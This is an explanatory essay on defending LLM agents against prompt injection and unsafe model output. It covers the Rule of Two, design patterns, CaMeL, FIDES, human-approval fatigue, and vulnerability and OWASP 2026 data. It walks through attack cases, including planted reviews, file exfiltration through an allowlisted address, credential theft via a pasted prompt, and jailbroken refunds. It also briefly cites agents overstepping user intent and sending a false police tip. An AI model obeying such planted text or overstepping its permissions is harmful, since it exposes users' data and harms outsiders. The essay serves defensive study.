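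A valid form can still contain a harmful value. The refund amount may be $900 for a $40 tent, the order number may have the right number of digits but belong to another customer, and the email address may be correctly written but belong to an attacker. The shop's code therefore still has to check each value against the customer's login and the price paid. A free-text field for the refund reason can contain anything.

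In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rank output types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from eight options carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. One bit is too little to hold instructions for another model, and it can't leak much. However, the answer can still be wrong, and a series of answers can leak more. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit order number. The shop should therefore limit the number of answers it accepts as well as their form.

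### Permissions for each user and each task

Least privilege can apply to the user, as when a database shows customers only their own orders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same limit for a customer service assistant's whole session.

Developers can also apply least privilege to each task, so that an agent answering a question about a delivery has access to the order lookup but not the refund tool. OWASP advises developers to give an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and fewer permissions in each. A developer can choose the tools in advance, or have a model choose them at the start of each task, before it reads anything untrusted. When Costa and colleagues tested the second method with GPT-4o, it cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20. But some attacks need only the tools that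 the task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move a private file to a public folder.

A permission can also cover more than its author realised. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant that runs in a virtual machine with a network allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. A malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the allowlist permitted the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now blocks requests to that service unless they carry the session's own token. It also advises developers to treat an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address.

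### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits how many risky properties an agent may combine in one session. Meta labels them with letters:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's rule allows an agent to have any two of the three properties. If a task needs all three, Meta requires a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but widens the third property to include changing data as well as sending it out.

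The shop's assistant reads product reviews, sees customers' orders and issues refunds, so it has all three properties. The shop could remove the assistant's access to orders and offer it only for product advice. It could also let the assistant draft refunds for an employee to approve. Removing the untrustworthy input is harder, because a customer's own message may be hostile even if the assistant never reads a review. An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

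The rule is easy to apply and works well against the theft of private data. It works less well against harm that an agent does to outsiders. The Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip was reading web pages and could submit forms, but it needed no private data, so under the rule it could have run unsupervised. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't deal with spam, agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers.

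### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take the stricter position that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so they describe six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | Main cost |
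|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A user's message can select the wrong action from the list | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email | The plan can't adapt to what the agent finds |
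| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | Distort the answer about its own document | The task must divide into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the information that the second model extracts | The first model has to plan without seeing the data |
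| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to isolated models | Falsify values inside the program | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the lookup that the message led to | The reply can't take account of the customer's wording |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot, which both help against a hostile user. Suppose a customer asks for a price and adds a long argument for a large discount. With context minimisation, the model turns the message into a search of current offers, the system deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone. The argument can affect which offers the system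 looks up, but it can't appear in the reply. The chatbot that offered a new Chevrolet for a dollar would have been much less likely to do so with this design.

A classifier that checks whether messages are about a shop's products labels each message as a whole, so a customer can attach a forbidden request to a proper question. An action selector avoids this problem because it can carry out only requests that the developer has already accepted.

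### CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind researchers found that an attacker can still tamper with the data the plan uses. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document and explain that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there even though its plan was correct.

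The researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives more detail on the tags it uses:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. It has not seen any emails, files or web pages, so their contents can't change the program.
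2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. The interpreter calls the tools, and neither model can call them directly.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and anything derived from the value inherits them.
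5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the values and their tags. It allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

In Bob's case, the interpreter has a record that the address came from the notes. If the address isn't already trusted under the policy, the user has to approve it before the document is sent.

CaMeL doesn't change the model, which David C called "inherently confusable", but keeps instructions and data apart in the interpreter.

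### A request to the shop's assistant

Suppose customer 5120 asks a CaMeL-style assistant to email a summary of the reviews of the Ridgeline tent, along with the delivery date of the customer's latest order. The privileged model might write this program:

```
order   = get_latest_order()
reviews = get_reviews("Ridgeline tent")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these reviews", reviews)
send_email(to=my_address(), body=[summary, order.delivery_date])
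```

The interpreter tags each value as it goes.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The shop's database | Customer 5120 and the shop |
| Reviews | The public | Anyone |
| Summary | The public | Anyone |
| Customer's address | The login | Customer 5120 and the shop |
| Body of the email | The database and the public | Customer 5120 and the shop |

The email's body combines public and private text, so only people who are allowed to read both parts may read the whole body. The shop's policy allows an email if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The recipient, customer 5120, is allowed to read both parts, so the interpreter sends the email.

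One of the reviews might contain an instruction to send customers' details to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that writes to anyone else, so the review can at most alter the summary.

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to send the order details to the tent repairer that reviewers recommend. The quarantined model finds an address in the reviews. The address has a valid form, but it came from the public and its owner isn't among the people who may read the order, so the interpreter stops and asks the customer. This is the right result if an attacker wrote the review, but the interpreter also stops if the repairer is genuine, because the tags are the same in both cases.

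A customer who jailbreaks the privileged model can get it to include a $900 refund for the $40 tent. CaMeL's tags won't block the refund because the amount comes from the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The refund tool therefore has to check the price itself.

Honest users can also pass on hostile requests. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt from an email into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of the 25 times Anthropic ran the prompt. CaMeL would also have treated that prompt as the user's request. It could have blocked the transfer only if a policy already restricted who may receive those credentials.

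The CaMeL researchers admit that writing and maintaining such policies is a burden. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even a restricted version of Python still has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

### How CaMeL performed in later tests

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging applications. The revised version of their paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an agent without a defence completed 84%.

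*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, found a much lower completion rate for CaMeL when it ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw and Progent, which restricts an agent's tools with rules that it can update during a task, each completed 59. SecureClaw let through 4 attacks and Progent let through 24. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so the 30% is no more definitive than the 77%.

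AgentDojo scores may also overstate how well designs that plan in advance work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing data. It introduces 60 longer tasks that all require this. These tasks also contain instructions from outsiders that the agent ought to follow, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did, because it depends heavily on its original program.

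Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also affected ordinary tasks the most with four of five models. They also found that agents were more vulnerable when users' requests were vague. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that used forged data instead of planted instructions. CaMeL's normal policies failed to stop 23.1% of these attacks, but a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence stopped them all.

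*INFUSE* (2026) is the main exception to this good security record. It added a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command shell and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The paper limits this result to its own adaptation of CaMeL. One possible reason is that a shell command can do almost anything, so a policy that allows or denies whole commands has little basis for telling safe ones from harmful ones. CaMeL's guarantee depends on tools that each do one well-defined thing.

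### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, also tracks where information came from, but its model plans as it goes. It works like this:

1. Every piece of data carries two labels. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other shows who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that combines them.
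2. The planning model begins with the user's request, which FIDES treats as trusted. It chooses one tool call at a time.
3. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading what it contains.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask an isolated model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also open a variable and read it, but then everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
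5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. It can require that a consequential action come from a trusted decision, and that everyone who receives a piece of data be allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can't plan this completely in advance. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no, and let the planning model read only that one bit. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the names into a variable, and the agent passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email could still cause a false appointment, but it couldn't make the agent do anything else.

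Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks in AgentDojo when GPT-4o had no defence. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them. A basic agent with the same labels and checks, but no hidden variables, also allowed none. The main benefit of the variables is therefore that the agent completes a higher percentage of tasks.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
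|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks. A company deciding whether to add any protection would compare the first and last columns, where the average falls from 84% to 50%. Some of the failures were intentional, because several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy should prevent. In other cases GPT-4o confused its variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, did better and raised FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks to 16 points.

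The tested version did not include constrained answers, such as a yes or no about a meeting, so the results don't show how well they work.

FIDES can also use more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended both designs to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times, compared with 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

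### Human approval

Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two fall back on asking a person for approval, so their protection in the hardest cases depends on how carefully people read requests. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs many commands. Users approved about 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

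In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which could simply reflect that most requests are harmless.

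The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also used the results to promote auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of the approvals. But older research on automated advice found the same kind of lapse. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events for those without one. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mostly of medical software, found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

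Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. It often detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, but it can still make mistakes, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

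Reducing the number of permission requests may help more than telling people to concentrate. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox cut requests by 84% in internal use, because Claude no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. A session with 100 requests would then have 16, well short of the 50 after which the testers caught so little. This comparison assumes that people review the remaining requests as carefully as the testers reviewed their early ones, which nobody has measured.

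The kind of approval request also matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, though many probably did so because they disliked the approach, not because they saw danger in it. A plan at least gives a person something worth reading. In the shop, an employee could approve refunds above $200, and code that checks the price could handle smaller ones. The request should show the order, the amount paid and where each value came from, because "Approve refund?" alone gives the employee little to judge.

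### The cost in usefulness

Critics object that strict designs prevent tasks people want assistants to do. For example, a user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list wants it to follow instructions it hasn't seen yet. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that an overly restrictive defence replaces unsafe actions with unfinished tasks and invented answers.

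People may also switch off a defence that gets in their way, even one that blocks every attack in a benchmark. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that a company seldom needs an agent that can do everything. This is convincing for the shop, because its customers mostly need a few services, which fixed actions can provide. But an assistant that manages someone's whole inbox can't be limited to a few fixed actions without losing useful work. Better models should reduce the part of this loss that comes from poor planning, as o1 did, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

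Restrictions can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's sandbox let Claude work longer without interruption because a person no longer had to check each command. Restrictions that achieve this usually limit the agent's environment and leave it free to plan within those limits.

### Text that the system is permitted to send

These designs control which actions a system takes and where its data goes, but none of them can detect whether a sentence is true or cruel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile calendar entry can still change the body of an email that the user asked for. In the shop, a planted review could turn the summary into a false announcement that the tent is unsafe, with a telephone number to call for a refund. The controls would let this email go out in the shop's name, because it is addressed to the correct recipient and contains only text that the customer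 is allowed to read.

A system can be reported as having no successful attacks and still produce harmful text. When Costa and colleagues checked the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, they dismissed some that changed only the agent's text and caused no forbidden action or leak. That is a reasonable way to measure what FIDES is meant to prevent.

Many harmful statements involve no attack. Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer to an honest question, and no check on permissions or data flow would have stopped it. Such checks would also allow instructions for making a poison, or a message that encourages self-harm, if the system is allowed to show its replies to the person who asked.

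The shop can prevent the model from writing text where the wording matters most. If a customer asks about returns, the model can choose the topic, and the shop's code can insert the relevant paragraph of the actual policy. For public complaints, the model can choose from twenty replies prewritten by an employee. It may choose an unsuitable reply, but it can't insult anybody or promise sixty days for returns. These replies won't help a customer with an unusual complaint, so the shop still needs an employee to answer some complaints.

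## How often these failures occur and how well they are repaired

Before paying for these designs, a company would want to know how often model output causes harm in practice, but the best available figures measure narrower things. LiLCVE, a dataset built by Ma and colleagues, counts vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody could exploit. The 2026 edition of OWASP's risk list also draws on records of incidents, which are supposed to be things that have already gone wrong. Neither counts the jailbreaks that caused no harm, so neither can show what share of harmful texts lead to an incident, which the opening calculation assumed to be 2%.

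### Vulnerabilities that need a model

Ma and colleagues searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers reviewed these vulnerabilities, tracing attacks from the attacker's input to the operation that did the damage. They labelled the vulnerabilities independently, then discussed their disagreements.

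Only 116 of the 2,888 were tied to language-model software, and only 41 of those (1.4% of the total) required a model to take part in the attack. The other 75 could be exploited without any model output. Some, for instance, let an attacker run code through a malicious model file as soon as the application loaded it. In an earlier collection, LLMSCBench, a model was necessary in just 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities. A large count of "AI vulnerabilities" may therefore consist mostly of ordinary flaws in AI software.

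Generated code or expressions accounted for 20 of the 41, database queries for 7, and the actions of agents and their tools for another 7. In 4, an application displayed model output unsafely, and in the remaining 3 the fault was in code that parses the output, such as code that extracts tool calls from a model's text.

The researchers found few display flaws partly because LiLCVE covers only open-source components, while many of the products in which Rehberger found image leaks are commercial services. A company that fixes a hosted service also has less reason to publish a CVE, since its customers have nothing to install.

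Just over half of the 41 vulnerabilities (51.2%) are rated critical. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far this exceeds the critical share among other flaws. In the abstract, the gap is 15.5 percentage points for other flaws in language-model software and 30.3 points for conventional flaws, but in the body the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The critical share of the other language-model flaws is therefore about 36% by the abstract's figures or about 22% by the body's.

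The direction is the same in both versions, as one would expect when nearly half the flaws let an attacker run code. But there are only 41 flaws, and even if they were a random sample of such flaws, the true critical share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The ratings also describe how much damage an attacker could do, not whether anyone tried.

### Flaws missing from the public record

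Results from automatic detection tools suggest that the 41 flaws in LiLCVE are a small part of what exists. One such tool, AgentFuzz, found 34 flaws in 20 agents, almost as many as LiLCVE contains for 230 components over three years. The comparison is rough because AgentFuzz tested agents that run tools, and many components on Huntr do not. Still, public databases contain only flaws that somebody has found, and standard scanners miss paths that run through a model.

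Failures are harder to measure in deployed applications, since researchers usually can't read the code. The LLMSmith tests don't provide a rate for the whole market, because the researchers picked likely targets.

A newer tool, TaintP2X (He and colleagues, 2026), looks for tainted paths from a prompt to several kinds of sink. Ma and colleagues point out that definitions in this field tend to suit a particular detection task and were not meant as a common standard. Adding up the tools' findings would therefore combine flaws that were defined differently, and might count the same flaw more than once.

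### An attempt to automate the repairs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the 116 flaws. They tried 20 combinations of five agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Each combination received a description of the flaw with any information about the real fix removed. AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws that need a model.

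A repair counted as successful only if the program still built and passed every security and functionality test. The researchers wrote several variants of each attack so that an agent couldn't succeed by blocking a single example. They replayed fixed hostile outputs instead of calling a live model. This made the results repeatable, and a live model wasn't needed to test whether the application is safe once a model has produced something harmful.

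On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and 36.6% of the other flaws in language-model software, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points from conventional software, but that comparison is much weaker because it relies on published benchmark scores, which the paper lists for only seven of the 20 combinations. Six of those seven scores come from versions of SWE-bench, a collection of general programming problems not chosen for being security flaws.

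Repair rates varied widely between models. Across the five agents, GPT-4o repaired about 10% of the flaws that need a model, while the newer GPT-5.2-Codex repaired about 36%. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 of these flaws (54%) and 56% of the other language-model flaws. All four models are now well behind the strongest available, so the experiment is a better guide to which flaws are hard to repair than to how many an agent could repair today.

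Adding up the attempts of all 20 combinations shows where the difficulty lies.

| What the flaw involved | Successful repairs | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 135 | 400 | 34% |
| Database queries | 16 | 132 | 12% |
| Actions of agents and tools | 12 | 116 | 10% |
| Display of model output | 5 | 64 | 8% |
| Parsing of model output | 33 | 60 | 55% |

Flaws in generated code are probably easier to repair than display flaws because the dangerous operation is often a single visible call, such as `eval`. Code that parses output also tends to have a clear structure, from which the agent can infer what the program should accept. To repair a display flaw, the agent has to block hostile markup while keeping the formatting that users want.

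Every kind of flaw was repaired by at least one combination, but 16 of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of the three hardest kinds. Fifteen repaired no display flaws. These zeros are weak evidence that an agent can't repair display flaws, because there were only four of them, and only two for the agents limited to Python. An agent with a 25.8% chance of repairing each flaw would fail on all four about 30% of the time. The combined rate of 8% is more informative, although it still comes from repeated attempts at the same four flaws.

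Differences between the two groups of flaws might explain part of the 10.8-point gap, so the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a successful repair in each group and equals 1 if the odds are the same. The ratio was 0.578 before adjustment and between 0.557 and 0.595 after separate adjustments for agent, programming language, severity and year.

Combining the adjustments raised it to as much as 0.776. At that value, a success rate of 36.6% would fall only to about 31%, so roughly half the gap would disappear. The paper gives no margin of error for the combined estimate but treats it as confirmation. The evidence that these flaws are harder to repair is therefore reasonable but not conclusive.

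The size of the developers' own repairs supports the same view. The median repair changed 43 lines of code for flaws that needed a model and 14 lines for other flaws, although both kinds of repair usually affected a single file.

### Repairs that solve half the problem

The 20 combinations failed 571 times on the flaws that need a model, including 102 times when the agent produced no usable patch. Of the other 469 failed patches, 219 kept the application working but left it open to attack, and 120 blocked the attack but broke something users needed. These partial repairs make up 72.3% of the failed patches. Ma and colleagues describe this figure as a share of all generated patches, but it leaves out the 201 that succeeded. With those included, the share is about half.

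A patch that fails to stop the attack is more dangerous than one that breaks a feature. A broken feature usually draws complaints, but an application that is still vulnerable passes its usual tests, so the developer may believe the flaw is gone.

One of the failed repairs was for LlamaIndex, where SQL written by a model could create files on the server. The agent added a filter that rejected queries containing certain words, but the filter also rejected harmless queries in which one of those words was part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used a control built into the database. It blocks the dangerous operation itself, however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reading.

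ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed model-written HTML without sanitising it. The agent added escaping to the code that normally prepares messages. This stopped three versions of the attack, but some messages took a different route through the program and never reached the new code. The developers' repair restored sanitising at the final point of display, which every message passes through.

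Both agents tried to clean up the model's text at a convenient place earlier in the program. Human developers have made the same mistake with the word filters in Neuron and Semantic Kernel. A company that uses an agent for such repairs should therefore test the sink with several forms of the attack and check that legitimate uses still work.

The experiment can't show how well human developers repair these flaws, because it uses their patches as the standard. The researchers kept a security test only if the developers' patch blocked it, so they would have excluded any attack that got past the patch. Every flaw in the dataset also has a patch, so LiLCVE doesn't show how many known flaws remain unpatched or how long users waited for a fix.

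Some official repairs are incomplete. For example, the LLMSmith researchers bypassed an earlier LlamaIndex fix. There are too few known cases to estimate how often repairs fail in general. Even a complete repair protects only the applications whose owners install it.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) published its latest list of risks on August 3, 2026. Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article by Respan, which sells AI testing, the new edition gives that vote three-quarters of the weight and incident records one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 records and could classify 6,639. The other 1,075, or 14%, lacked enough detail to classify.

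| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation (called overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. In the OWASP (2026) press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. The two differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident record. Many of the misinformation incidents presumably resemble Air Canada's false answer about fares.

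Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the incident records as coming from public vulnerability databases, and Respan adds a database of AI harms. An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw, often one that a researcher reported before anybody exploited it, whereas an entry in a harm database describes an event. An "incident" may therefore not have harmed anyone, and the ranking of risks by incident count depends partly on how many records came from each kind of source. More harm reports would probably move misinformation up the ranking, and more vulnerability records would probably move up risks that involve faulty code.

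Under either description, the count has no denominator. If the records contained 300 cases of some failure, a company could not estimate its own risk without also knowing how many applications were running and how often people had attacked them.

### Why improper output handling fell

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth on OWASP's list, the largest drop of any risk. A risk can become more common and still fall in rank if others grow faster, and Invicti interprets the drop as a sign that every risk above it became more urgent. OWASP also widened the category, which now covers text that takes effect in a programmer's terminal, programs that automatically fetch addresses found in a reply, and insecure code written by AI assistants.

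The incident data probably didn't cause most of the fall. If OWASP had used its published weights to average each risk's rank in the vote and in the incident records, a risk ranked fifth in the vote and tenth in the records would score 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25. The risk ranked last in the vote would score at least 7.75, even if it ranked first in the records, and so would finish lower. OWASP's real formula may be different, but with these weights a risk is unlikely to come last unless voters rank it near the bottom. Voters had already moved this risk from second to fifth in 2025, before OWASP used any incident data.

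Voters may have ranked improper output handling lower because they think developers now handle output better. The standard repairs are well known, and web frameworks include some of them. OWASP makes a similar argument about prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, writes that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

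This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. The count could be low because attacks are rare, because defences stop them or because nobody reports them. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies had blocked. The output-handling flaws disclosed in Discourse, Drupal, Semantic Kernel and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 show that experienced developers still mishandle output.

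The records are certainly incomplete, because some failures go unreported. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies that find a problem in their own product may also never publish it. New laws may not help much. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Europe's newest reporting duty took effect in September 2026 but is not aimed at these failures.

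Under-reporting would make output-handling failures rank too low only if it hid them more than other failures. In open-source software it probably hides them less, because vulnerability databases were built to record flaws such as cross-site scripting and code injection. By contrast, an agent's misuse of a permission it was deliberately given may never be assigned a CVE, since no line of code is wrong. Hosted products are an exception, because their display flaws can be removed without a public record.

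Some cases may also have moved to other categories. If a planted review makes the online shop's assistant refund $900 for a $40 tent, one analyst could file the case under prompt injection because the review changed the model's behaviour. Another could choose excessive agency because the assistant could issue refunds without approval, and a third could choose improper output handling because the payment code never compared the amount with the price.

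OWASP's own diagram makes such disagreements likely. It places both excessive agency and improper output handling among the amplifiers, which usually worsen an attack rather than start it, according to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026). An analyst who files each case under its starting point would rarely choose either. Respan adds that OWASP now has a separate list for agents that act with some independence, so a few cases may belong there instead.

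*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, gives a reason to doubt this explanation. It says OWASP added little to its description of excessive agency, and attributes the category's rise to the spread of agents, which turned an expected problem into a real one. If so, the category didn't grow by absorbing the neighbouring category's definition. But this only weakens the explanation, because analysts can apply an unchanged definition differently once agents are common.

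Of the 41 flaws in LiLCVE, 34 (83%) fit fairly well into OWASP's category of improper output handling, which OWASP ranks last of ten. The other 7 involve the actions of agents. The two results are compatible because LiLCVE contains only software flaws that need a model, while OWASP's list also covers false answers, poisoned training data, compromised components and runaway costs. OWASP's ranking could therefore lead developers to underestimate the risk if their application runs or displays model output.

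The label LLM05 meant improper output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in 2026, so a count over time that ignores the edition would combine unrelated problems. The competing explanations would be easier to test if OWASP published its vote and incident rankings side by side and labelled each incident with every category it involved, so that the refund would appear under all three.
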